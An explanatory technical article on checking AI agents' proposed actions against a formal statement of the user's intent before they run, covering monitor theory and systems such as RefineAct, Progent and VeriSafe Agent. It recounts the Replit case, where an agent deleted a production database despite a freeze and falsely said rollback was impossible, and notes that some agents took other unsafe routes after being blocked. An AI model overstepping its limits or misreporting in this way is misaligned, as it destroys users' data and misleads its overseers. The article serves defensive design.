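# Checking an AI Agent's Actions Against the Intent of Its Task Before They Run, and Regenerating Rejected Ones

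## What the check does and where it sits in an agent's loop

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so the text it generates can change a file, send an email or move money. Some of the actions it proposes do not match what its user asked for. One safeguard is a component called the checker, which runs after the agent proposes an action and before that action is executed. The checker compares this candidate action with a task-intent specification, a structured or formal statement of what the user wants done and what must not happen along the way. If the action fails the comparison, it does not run, and the agent produces a new one in a step called regeneration.

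An incident in July 2025 shows the gap that such a layer fills. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent, which wrote and ran code based on his descriptions in ordinary language. As Fortune (2025) reported, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he later resumed work and tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, but the agent broke that one too. He concluded that apps of this kind give users "no way to enforce a code freeze".

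Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, which the agent had told him was impossible. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), a paper on a checking layer of the same name, uses the case as its motivating example and calls the loss irreversible, which is an overstatement. The paper's diagnosis does not depend on that claim. It is that no component compared the deletion command with Lemkin's instruction before the database received it.

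### From instruction to execution

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) defines a tool-calling agent as a language model with a list of tools that it can invoke by generating a tool call. The model only produces text. A surrounding program finds the tool's name and arguments in that text, runs the tool, and adds the result, called the observation, to the model's input. The model then generates its next proposal, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer instead of a tool call.

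Batole and colleagues use the instruction "transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000" as an example. In a good run, the model first proposes a balance check, and the program runs it and returns, say, $1,340. The model then proposes the transfer, the bank carries it out, and the model reports that it has finished. In a bad run, the model proposes the transfer first. Batole and colleagues point out that standard agent frameworks can execute an action as soon as the model produces it, so Alice receives the money before any component has checked the balance.

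The check runs after the model writes an action and before the program executes it. RefineAct inserts the check by overriding the function through which the agent announces its next action. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, a system for phone agents that intercepts taps and typed text before they reach the app. Both systems work with an existing agent without retraining the model.

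Checking an action after it runs is of little use if the action can't be undone, as with a payment or a sent message. This holds even though, as Lee and colleagues concede, a reviewer who has the resulting screen judges more accurately. A check before execution has to predict what the action will do, which Lee and colleagues observe can be as hard as choosing the action in the first place. They get around part of this difficulty by having app developers add a small library to the app, which returns the change of state that a tap would cause. A command line or an arbitrary website has no such library.

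### The problem stated formally

Batole and colleagues define an intent *I* as a pair (*G*, *C*). *G* is a goal predicate, a statement that is true or false of a state of the world and describes the end the user wants. *C* is a set of constraint predicates that must hold throughout. An action consists of an operation, its parameters, a precondition (what must be true before it runs) and a postcondition (what is taken to be true after it). A plan π is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Starting from a state *s*₀, it passes through states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and ends in the state π(*s*₀). The plan is correct with respect to *I* if and only if both of these hold:

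- Goal achievement: *G*(π(*s*₀)) is true.
- Constraint preservation: for every state *s*ᵢ along the way and every constraint *c* in *C*, *c*(*s*ᵢ) is true.

The second condition rules out plans that violate a constraint partway through, even if they later undo the damage. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a database's structure and not to delete any data without permission. The agent drops the tables, builds new ones and restores the contents from a backup. The final state satisfies *G*, and the user may never notice anything. The plan is still incorrect, because the data did not exist in an intermediate state. For the same reason, Lemkin's successful rollback does not make the Replit agent's run correct.

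This definition limits a checker in two ways. First, correctness depends on the function *F* that the system uses to translate the user's sentence into (*G*, *C*). If *F* drops the words about the balance, a transfer out of an account holding $600 counts as correct. Second, the definition applies to a whole plan, but a running agent commits to one action at a time, and its later actions do not exist yet. A checker can test each step against *C* if it can predict the next state, but for *G* it can at best check whether the step lies on some route to the goal. RefineAct does this by drawing up its own plan beforehand and comparing the agent's proposed actions with it.

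### Prompts, permissions and review after the fact

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the prompt, which is still the easiest safeguard to add. Such an instruction affects what runs only by changing what the model is likely to generate. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much this matters by simulating a user who steers an agent through a procurement project, asks for steps out of order, cancels some, and mentions finished steps again without wanting them redone. The agent had to execute each eligible step exactly once. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B, without reasoning before each turn, completed 38% of the episodes without error when the rules and the record of the task were only in the conversation. An always accurate checklist in the prompt raised this to 55%, and an explicit directive at every turn ("already done", "blocked")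 raised it to 84%. With a gate that also refused any booking that broke the rules, it reached 98%. In one logged episode, the model's output described a step as "already marked DONE in the checklist", but the model booked it again.

Reasoning before each turn narrowed these gaps. The gate is only as useful as its judgements are accurate, and on some tasks it does harm. On a benchmark where the system had to judge from free text whether an action had become due, a smaller model did worse when that judgement was enforced than when it had only the transcript.

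Fixed permissions do not rely on the model's cooperation. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development databases from production ones, Fortune reported. A barrier of that kind would probably have stopped the deletion whatever the model generated. But fixed permissions take no account of the task. If one user asks for old records to be deleted and another forbids it, a permission set in advance allows or blocks the deletion for both. Schneider made a similar complaint about operating systems in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The principle of least privilege calls for the minimum access a task needs, but operating systems define permissions in terms of files and users, which are too coarse to express that minimum. A task-intent specification applies the principle to a single instruction. It can be used alongside fixed permissions,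 since monitors run in tandem enforce all of their policies together.

Review after the fact is still useful for reversible work and for finding out what went wrong. It was enough in Lemkin's case by luck, because a working rollback existed and he tried it despite what the agent had told him.

### What a monitor can guarantee

The question of what such a layer can guarantee predates language models. Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has no information about the future, so the policy must define violations that occur at a definite point and that nothing the program does later could repair. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only policies of this form, which are called safety properties and usually summarised as "nothing bad happens".

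His example is a rule that a program may send no messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and refuses every send in the second. In a rule about commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step.

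For (*G*, *C*), this means that a monitor can enforce the constraints but not the goal. An agent that has done nothing so far has broken no constraint and might still finish the task. A checker can stop the agent from declaring success before the goal holds, as RefineAct does, but this is also a safety rule. It prevents a false report but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can suppress a single action and let the program carry on, insert actions of their own, or do both. It sets two standards for them. Soundness requires that everything reaching the outside world obey the policy, and transparency requires that the monitor preserve the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed it. Both standards have a counterpart in an intent checker, which violates soundness when it passes an action that went against the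 user's intent (a miss) and transparency when it blocks one that served the intent (a false rejection).

A later paper, *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), showed that an editing monitor can enforce more than safety properties. It holds actions back while the program continues as if they had run, and releases them once they form an acceptable sequence, much as a database commits a transaction. This works only if the program can continue for a while without the actions' real results. For example, a monitor can't hold back an email until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the email is sent.

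An agent is in that position at nearly every step, since its next proposal depends on the last observation. The 2003 paper covers this case. If a monitor has to let each valid action through before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any action, then being able to suppress and insert actions doesn't let the monitor enforce any additional policies. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same limit for tool-using agents. No gate that acts before irreversible calls can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate can't retract a payment that has gone through, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops runs in which the confirmation would have come.

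All of this assumes that the monitor can prevent the actions it checks. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The passage of time is the clearest example of something a monitor can only observe, and a deadline can expire while the check is still running.

### Blocking and regenerating

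A layer that asks for another action cannot guarantee more than one that only refuses. Schneider considered notifying the program so that it could substitute another step, and found that this would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Ray proves the same for gates that replace one action with another, but adds that replacement can make the gate less burdensome for the user. The benefit of regeneration is that the agent can finish its task more often, depending on what it proposes next.

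Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can use the same division of labour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a component called a shield, which sits either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe choice. In the second arrangement, the learner can submit a ranking of actions. The shield takes the first safe one, and picks its own only if the whole ranking is unsafe. Regeneration is like a ranking that the agent produces one entry at a time, except that a language-model checker usually has no safe action of its own to fall back on if it rejects every entry.

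A shield can also block actions that would cause harm several steps later. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, with up to two litres flowing in per second and possibly none flowing out. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A check that considered only the next second would allow it at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The shield can look ahead because its designers gave it a coarse model of the tank. Nobody has a comparable model for an agent with a shell or a web browser, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly attributes only one-step or short-horizon guarantees to runtime monitors for such agents.

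*MENTOR* (2026) applies shielding to language-model agents in settings where a written procedure can replace the model of the world. If the procedure requires an agent to check the distance before booking a train, and the agent tries to book first, the call does not run. The agent receives the passage it violated and a suggested call that makes progress. A second version changes the model's word probabilities while it writes the tool call, so that it proposes fewer forbidden calls.

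The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) ends the whole run at the first blocked action instead of letting the agent replan. This is the right outcome if the user's request was harmful, but if the request was legitimate and the agent merely took the steps in the wrong order, the user gets nothing. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) leaves that distinction to the agent. After a warning, the agent either refuses the task or revises the action, and the guard checks the revision.

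Blocking alone is sometimes enough. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that a refusal can raise task success by preventing a silent error from which the agent could not have recovered. In the procurement experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that a mindless policy of attempting every requested step scored a perfect 1.00 behind a gate with the correct task record, but there the user's messages kept supplying the next step. An agent that has to work out the next step itself must be prompted to try again after a refusal, and its second attempt may not be better. The survey notes that some agents turned to other unsafe routes after a guard had blocked the direct one, so a regenerated action needs the same check as the original.

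### The loop with the check in it

In the pseudocode below, the checker can pass an action, ask the user about it, or reject it. RefineAct has two kinds of rejection, one for actions that come too early and one for actions that match a forbidden pattern, but both send the agent back with feedback. The retry limit is the number of regenerated candidates the layer allows. If the action is still rejected at that limit, a fail-closed layer stops, while a fail-open layer lets the action run. RefineAct lets a rejected action run after three attempts unless it is a final answer.

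The check works only if the agent can affect the outside world solely through `execute` and cannot alter the checker or its records. Schneider listed both conditions for his monitors and warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find.

```
spec    = write_specification(instruction)     # the intent (G, C)
history = [instruction]
retries = 0

while true:
    candidate = agent.propose(history)         # nothing has run yet
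    verdict, reason = checker.check(candidate, spec, history)

    if verdict == ASK_USER:
        if user.approves(candidate):
            verdict = PASS
        else:
            verdict, reason = REJECT, "the user declined"

    if verdict == REJECT:
        if retries < retry_limit:
            retries = retries + 1
            history.append(candidate, reason)  # without this line the agent

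# resamples blind
            continue                           # regenerate
        if fail_closed:
            stop and report to the user
        # fail-open: the rejected candidate goes ahead

    retries = 0
    if candidate is a final answer:
        return candidate

    observation = execute(candidate)           # first effect on the world
    history.append(candidate, observation)
```

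## Writing down what the user wants in a form that can be checked

In the formal definition above, a function *F* turns the user's sentence into a goal *G* and constraints *C*. In practice, *F* is almost always a language model with a prompt. Its output can take several forms, which differ in how much they can express, what someone must supply before they can be used, and whether a program or another model evaluates them.

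The simplest choice is to keep the user's instruction as written, which preserves its full meaning. But only a language model can compare an action with it, so every action needs a fresh judgement, and two runs may judge the same action differently. With a formal specification, the model interprets the instruction once, at the start of the task, and a person can inspect the result. A program then applies the specification in the same way at every step, so any mistake in the interpretation is also repeated at every step.

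### Lists of permitted calls

If an agent acts by calling named tools with typed arguments, a specification can list the calls that the task may use. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes such a list for each request. For every call, the list records whether the agent may use it, a condition on its arguments written as a regular expression (a text pattern), and a short rationale for human readers. A program blocks any call that the list does not allow.

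In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The model's policy forbids deleting emails and allows sending them only if the sender matches "alice", the recipient matches "@work.com", and the subject contains "urgent". The subject condition departs from the request, because Alice wanted replies to urgent emails whatever their subject lines, and the policy would block a reply titled "Re: server down". Under the policy's rationale, the recipient must also be on the list of work addresses, but the pattern accepts any address containing "@work.com", including one at work.com.example.net. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, possibly automated ones, to make sure that rationales and conditions agree.

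The model that writes the policy sees only material that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't see the text of emails, which a stranger could have written. This protects the policy from hidden instructions, but the model also can't foresee what a task like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" will need. Policies can be too narrow in simpler cases as well. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. Part of the drop occurred because the policy blocked steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the rather basic agent then got stuck.

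*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the list change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool depending on their arguments. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and a call that matches no rule does not run. Suppose a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so a language model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.

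An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows only calls that the current one already allows, it is a narrowing and takes effect immediately. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. If a malicious email tricks the model into adding `send_email` to the policy, for example, the change needs approval before it takes effect. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads, only 6% of the updates were expansions.

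The solver compares policies only with each other, so it doesn't check whether they match what the user meant. If the first policy is too permissive, later ones can be too. Shi and colleagues list ambiguous tasks as one possible cause.

Lists like these cover only part of *C*. Each condition refers to the arguments of a single call, so a rule can't directly express "transfer the money only after checking the balance", although Progent could approximate it by adding the transfer tool after the balance is returned. Nothing in the lists corresponds to *G*. Shi and colleagues also exclude graphical interfaces, where an action is a click at a position on a screen.

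### Rules with conditions: the restaurant example

VeriSafe Agent handles taps on a phone by describing what they do in the app. Its specifications consist of Horn clauses, formulas of the form *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ → *o*, in which all the conditions *p* must hold before the agent may take step *o*. RefineAct encodes its specifications as Horn clauses as well. Lee and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM" and to do nothing if the restaurant has no table then. The language model produces three rules:

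| Rule | Conclusion | Conditions, all of which must hold |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | `Reserve` | `RestaurantInfo(name = "R")` and `ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available = True)` |
| R₂ | `Done` | `Reserve` and `ReserveResult(success = True)` |
| R₃ | `Done` | `RestaurantInfo(name = "R")` and `ReserveInfo(date = Today, time < 19:00, available ≠ True)` |

R₁ sets the conditions for booking. R₂ completes the task once the booking has succeeded. Its conditions include the conclusion of R₁, which fixes the order of the two steps. R₃ is the "do nothing" branch. Because some rules end in `Done`, the specification describes the goal as well as the constraints, which a list of permitted calls can't do.

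Every variable has one of six types: string, number, Boolean (true or false), enumeration (one of a fixed set of values), date or time. In the example, `name` is a string, `available` and `success` are Booleans, `date` is a date, and `time` is a time. VeriSafe Agent treats two strings as equal if a model that represents meaning as numbers rates them as similar enough, so "Jan 01" can match "January 1st".

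A variable stays undefined until the app has supplied a value, and any constraint on an undefined variable counts as false. In R₃, `available ≠ True` is therefore false before the agent has looked for a table, so the agent can't complete the task by skipping the check.

The language model can only choose predicates from states that the app's developers have defined, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of typed variables. For the restaurant task, the developers would have to define `RestaurantInfo`, `ReserveInfo` and `ReserveResult`. They also attach triggers to the code that responds to taps. When the agent taps the search button, for example, the trigger reads the text in the search field and reports it as the new value of `name` before the app's own code runs. If a value depends on a server's response, as the success of a booking does, the developers' code reports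 it after the response arrives.

Lee and colleagues estimate that developers would need to write 5 to 10 lines of code per state, but they didn't test whether developers would do this. Their experiments used 18 commercial apps whose source code they didn't have, so they annotated the screens by hand. Developers also have to choose how detailed the states should be. Lee and colleagues warn that very detailed states cause false rejections and coarse ones cause misses, and they recommend starting with detailed states and loosening them.

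The three rules are well formed, but they do not quite match the instruction. If the agent tries 18:30 and finds no table, all the conditions of R₃ hold and the task counts as complete, even though a table may be free at 17:30. The user presumably meant "do nothing if there is no table at any time before 7 PM". A variable for the earliest free table would fix this, but only if a developer had thought to define one. The model also added `date = Today`, which is a sensible guess. The rules leave out the number of guests, so a table for one would pass the check.

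### Temporal logic

Horn clauses express order by making one step a condition of the next. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for time. G(*p*) means that *p* holds from now on, F(*p*) that *p* holds at some point, and *p* U *q* that *p* holds until *q* does. In LTL, Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file is G(read → G(¬send)).

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) applies LTL to plans for household robots before the robot starts moving. A language model translates the task "Heat water, add tea, serve" into

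F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve).

The syntax is correct, but the formula doesn't specify the order of the steps, which the user's sentence conveyed with two commas. A robot that serves an empty cup, then adds tea and heats the water last would satisfy it. The formula F(heat_water ∧ F(add_tea ∧ F(serve))) requires the steps in sequence, but it still allows an additional, premature serving. Ruling that out requires further clauses such as (¬serve) U add_tea.

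A formula made up only of F operators is only a goal, which a step-by-step checker can't enforce. The parts of a temporal specification that are useful for a check before execution are those that forbid something, either permanently or until another event occurs.

VerifyLLM extracts the names of the steps from its temporal logic formula and puts them into a prompt with the task description and a few neighbouring actions. A language model then decides whether to keep, move or remove each action or to add a missing one. VerifyLLM never evaluates the formula against the plan, so it is closer to a judge model given a plain-language instruction than to a logic checker. Grigorev and colleagues compared the corrected plans with reference plans, using a score that is 1 for identical sequences. With Claude as the model, the full system scored 0.183, compared with 0.178 without the translation into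 logic and 0.072 without the language model's review. These results are weak evidence about temporal logic because the prompt leaves out the formula's operators.

### Catching a bad translation

VeriSafe Agent checks the syntax and types of each draft specification before using it. If the model writes `RestaurantInfo(name ≥ 100)`, the check fails because the developers defined `name as a string, and the model gets an error message and tries again. RefineAct does the same with a Prolog interpreter. VerifyLLM passes its formulas to Spot, a software library for temporal logic, and allows up to three retries. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. They catch malformed formulas and mismatched types, but a formula can pass them and still not mean what the user wanted.

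A solver can also test whether the conditions in a specification contradict each other. *SatIR* (2026), a system for matching patients with clinical trials, runs both kinds of test and still needs a further check for meaning. This last check catches errors such as reversed conditions, missing qualifiers and qualifiers attached to the wrong thing. If a user asked an agent to archive unread newsletters, a similar error would be dropping the word "unread". When SatIR repeatedly fails to formalise a requirement, it may weaken or skip it and record that it did so. In a search system, this may do no more than add some irrelevant results, but in an agent it would remove a constraint that the user believes is in force, so the user should at least be told.

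A specification can be too weak or too strong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires the output to be in increasing order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the opposite error. A model had to specify a program that finds the first longest string in a list. Its specification compiled, but no answer could satisfy it when the longest string appeared twice. In an agent's checker, weak specifications lead to misses and strong ones to false rejections. Misses are harder to notice. As *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out, a check against a weak specification can report no violation for an unsafe plan and give false assurance.

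To find errors of meaning, VeriSafe Agent has a second language model translate its specification back into English. A third compares this description with the user's instruction and reports any discrepancies to the first. Amster and colleagues measured how well this method works on software and mathematics. They assembled 3,234 pairs, each with an English requirement and a statement in one of four formal languages. Some statements were faithful and others contained deliberate errors. About a third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing that a statement had been edited. The score was the average of the rates at which the method accepted faithful statements and rejected unfaithful ones.

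A single model that saw both the requirement and the formal statement scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. The method that translates the statement back into English scored between 87.9 and 93.1. Part of this gain came from its prompt, which listed harmless rewrites and typical errors, since the single model scored 83.0 to 88.9 with the same list. The method works better if the model that writes the English description can't see the requirement. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, the share of unfaithful statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, presumably because the description began to echo the requirement. An agent's checking layer should therefore keep the user's instruction away from the model that describes the rules.

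The benefit is smaller for strong models. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, weaker judges gained up to 27 points over a single call, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well in a single call with the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on mathematical statements, in which translating back into English did clearly worse than judging directly.

Translating R₃ of the restaurant example back into English would probably not expose its flaw. The result would be something like "if restaurant R is not available before 7 PM today, the task is complete", which closely resembles what the user wrote and is vague on exactly the point the rule gets wrong. Concrete cases are better at exposing the error. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications of programming problems by running them on concrete inputs and outputs, and a judge model missed 26% of the failures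 that these tests caught. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) similarly found that judge models noticed obvious fabrications but missed subtle manipulation. Users don't supply test suites with their instructions, but a layer could show the user one revealing case, such as "18:30 is full and 17:30 is free", and ask what should happen.

VeriSafe Agent also stores the rules from instructions it has translated and verified. For later instructions in the same app, it gives the model the predicates that worked before. This helps the model avoid choosing a wrong or invented predicate when an app defines a great many, but it doesn't show the model how to interpret a new instruction. A wrong rule that passed verification could also spread to other tasks. Lee and colleagues tested this feature assuming that a suitable store of rules already existed. They suggest building one by asking users whether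 their tasks succeeded.

Finally, the system can run the whole process several times and take the most common verdict. On 50 difficult instructions, this raised VeriSafe Agent's accuracy to 96%, or 100% with stored predicates. Voting removes random errors but not those the model makes every time. It also hides disagreement that could reveal an ambiguous instruction. For example, "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM" could refer to the time of the meal or to a deadline for making the booking. If the translations are split between these two readings, the user should decide which one is meant.

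### How faithful the translations are

Most published measurements concern temporal logic and program specifications, not everyday instructions to agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that language models write syntactically valid linear temporal logic (LTL) more than 90% of the time, but that no study has reduced errors in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 1,475 formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), described each in English in four ways, and had language models translate the descriptions back into LTL. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was correct 67.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 62.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.5%. Adding a few examples raised accuracy by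 0.4 to 4 percentage points. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. A short instruction with an exception inside a condition may therefore be harder to translate than a long list of simple requests.

These formulas contained abstract placeholders. When Bayat and colleagues replaced them with coloured regions that a robot had to visit or avoid, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate was 48.4%. The model now also had to connect words with things in the environment, which is called grounding. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had already criticised the near-perfect scores on older benchmarks because those benchmarks left grounding out. The translation was clearly the weak point, since the control software found a controller for 97% of the correct translations of a kind it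 supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its specification.

The figures probably overstate the problem for a short request to a current model. Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, and some are far more convoluted than anything a person would ask for. Language models wrote most of the English descriptions, and average success rose by 9 to 11 points after the researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and corrected them where necessary. Newer models have appeared since. But the robot experiment is closer to an agent's work than the abstract one, because an agent also has to work out which file, contact or button the user means.

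The choice of formal language matters too. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. At best, 26.6% of their attempts were syntactically valid, and only 8.6% were correct in meaning. Some errors came from the syntax of other languages, such as semicolons, which TLA+ does not use. These results favor small languages and familiar formats. Progent's policies use JSON, which Shi and colleagues chose partly because models have seen so much of it in training, and RefineAct restricts its first translation to a single predicate. None of these papers translates the same instructions into several forms, so it is unknown how much a simpler form improves faithfulness.

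Specifications need review even when they are meant to serve as the standard. Amster and colleagues mention a benchmark for verified code whose creators read through their specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated from the task.

### Instructions that leave things open

Even a perfect translation of the user's request can't include a decision the user never made. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, watched eight people work with a spreadsheet agent, and three had trouble turning their goals into concrete instructions. The researchers then built PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that infers what the user wants and, before it starts, lists decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values. The user can add, remove, reorder or reword the entries.

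In a study with 16 participants, nine used this list, and five said it had pointed out discrepancies they would have missed. Participants completed about as many subtasks with PISTA (53%) as with a version that had none of its special features (50%). Because that version lacked all the features at once, we can't tell from this comparison what the list contributed. PISTA also uses the list to guide the agent, not to check its actions. Still, an edited list of this kind would be a good starting point for a task-intent specification, because it records decisions that the original instruction left out.

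Other systems ask the user to approve a specification. Bayat and colleagues translate the formula back into English using fixed grammatical templates rather than a model, which could hide an error, and ask the user to confirm the result. Conseca can show the user its policy and rationales before the task begins. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that working out a specification interactively made developers significantly more accurate on benchmark problems. Approval is a weaker check if users only skim what they approve, and Sabouri and colleagues cite research in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people.

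Users often discover what they want when they see a result they don't like. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 messages in which users of coding agents corrected or clarified something. In 135 of them, the user pointed out a problem without stating what the result should be. *LiveAsset* therefore interprets each correction together with the agent's work before and after the revision, and derives an intent with three parts: an explanation of the context and the reason, a list of requirements, and related facts.

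For example, a user asks for a video script reviewing a hair styler and objects when the draft invents a claim about how much time the styler saves. The explanation is that personal claims in a review should reflect real experience. The requirement is to insert a placeholder when the time saved is unknown, and the fact is that this user has not timed the device.

Liu and colleagues check separately whether an intent applies and whether the agent has fulfilled it. For a request *q* and the agent's actions and results *y*, intent *j* has an applicability condition α*ⱼ* and a criterion β*ⱼ*. The agent's work is acceptable if β*ⱼ*(*q*, *y*) = 1 for every intent with α*ⱼ*(*q*, *y*) = 1. The applicability condition is needed because a preference learned last month may not suit today's request. The constraints in *C* have no such condition, since they come from a single instruction and hold throughout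 its task. A language model judges both α and β.

LiveAsset runs its check after the agent's tool calls have taken effect and before the user receives the reply, so it can correct a script but can't stop a payment. A checking layer could apply the same learned intents before execution, but it would have to predict each action's result. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the system with simulated users, who had access to each task's evaluation criteria and may give more consistent feedback than real people.

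The most direct way to resolve an open instruction is to ask the user. Tsai and Bagdasarian warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire users, who then grant too many permissions, and *Intent Formalization* lists what is worth clarifying as an unsolved question. One workable rule would be to ask only when two plausible translations lead to different verdicts on an action that is hard to undo. Progent's solver could help, since it can already determine whether one policy allows calls that another does not. Comparing translations would not catch a detail that all of them leave out, such as the party size in the restaurant example. To catch that, the layer could compare the specification with the fields of the booking form and ask about any that the agent would otherwise guess.

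## Checking an action with explicit rules

A logic checker is a program that compares candidate actions with a formal specification. Its verdicts go wrong when its rules or its record of what has happened so far are wrong. RefineAct shows how easily this happens, because the worked example that Batole and colleagues published with their algorithm contains a mistake.

### How RefineAct plans a task

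RefineAct begins by having a language model translate the instruction into a single fact in Prolog, a programming language that answers queries by searching for proofs. The fact, `user_goal`, has three parts: a name for the goal, a list of parameters and a list of labels for constraints. For "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", it looks like this:

```
user_goal(transfer_money,
          [param(recipient, alice), param(amount, 500),
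           param(threshold, 1000)],
          [balance_check]).
```

The model must produce exactly one such fact, even if the instruction describes several steps, so that it identifies the overall aim before choosing tools. The fact here already omits the requirement that the balance be above 1000, since it only lists that number under the name "threshold". The meaning of the label `balance_check` depends on how a second model call interprets it.

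That second call turns the goal into steps using two rules from refinement calculus, a method of deriving programs from specifications. The notation *G*: [*pre*, *post*] means a goal that starts in a state where *pre* holds and ends in one where *post* holds.

- Sequential composition splits *G* at an intermediate condition *mid*, which gives *G*₁: [*pre*, *mid*] followed by *G*₂: [*mid*, *post*].
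- Instantiation replaces a subgoal with a tool *t*, provided that running *t* when *pre* holds guarantees *post*. The usual notation for this guarantee is {*pre*} *t* {*post*}.

If all the guarantees hold, the finished plan achieves the goal, and Batole and colleagues therefore describe such plans as correct by construction. But RefineAct doesn't prove the guarantees. A language model chooses the conditions and tools after reading short descriptions of the tools, and Prolog checks only that the result is well formed. The plan for the transfer has two steps:

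| Step | Tool | Precondition | Postcondition | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `check_balance` | `true` | `balance_known(B)` | none |
| 2 | `transfer_money`, $500 to Alice | `balance_known(B)` | `transfer_complete` | security: confirm with the user |

The intermediate condition is `balance_known(B)`, where `B` stands for whatever the balance turns out to be. A constraint in the last column means the step needs the user's confirmation. The model also writes a list of risky patterns. Each pattern specifies a tool, text to look for in that tool's input, and whether to reject the action or ask for consent.

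### How RefineAct judges a proposed action

When the agent proposes an action, RefineAct first searches the action's input for the risky patterns listed for the tool being used. It tries the longest patterns first, so more specific ones take priority. For example, it rejects `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on a computer, but only asks for consent for the shorter pattern `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents. If the plan contains a command with a blank, such as `rm <identified_files>`, RefineAct makes a pattern from the fixed part and asks for consent every time the agent uses it.

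If no pattern forbids the action, RefineAct looks up the planned steps that use the same tool and sorts them into three groups:

- Completed: RefineAct has already approved an action for this step.
- Ready: the precondition is `true`, or it is in the set of satisfied postconditions, which is RefineAct's record of what earlier steps have achieved.
- Blocked: no earlier step has established the precondition.

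RefineAct matches the action to the ready step with the lowest number. After approval, it marks the step as completed and adds the step's postcondition to the set. If only blocked steps remain, it identifies the missing precondition and suggests a tool that would establish it. A final answer passes a separate check only if the postcondition of the plan's last step is in the set.

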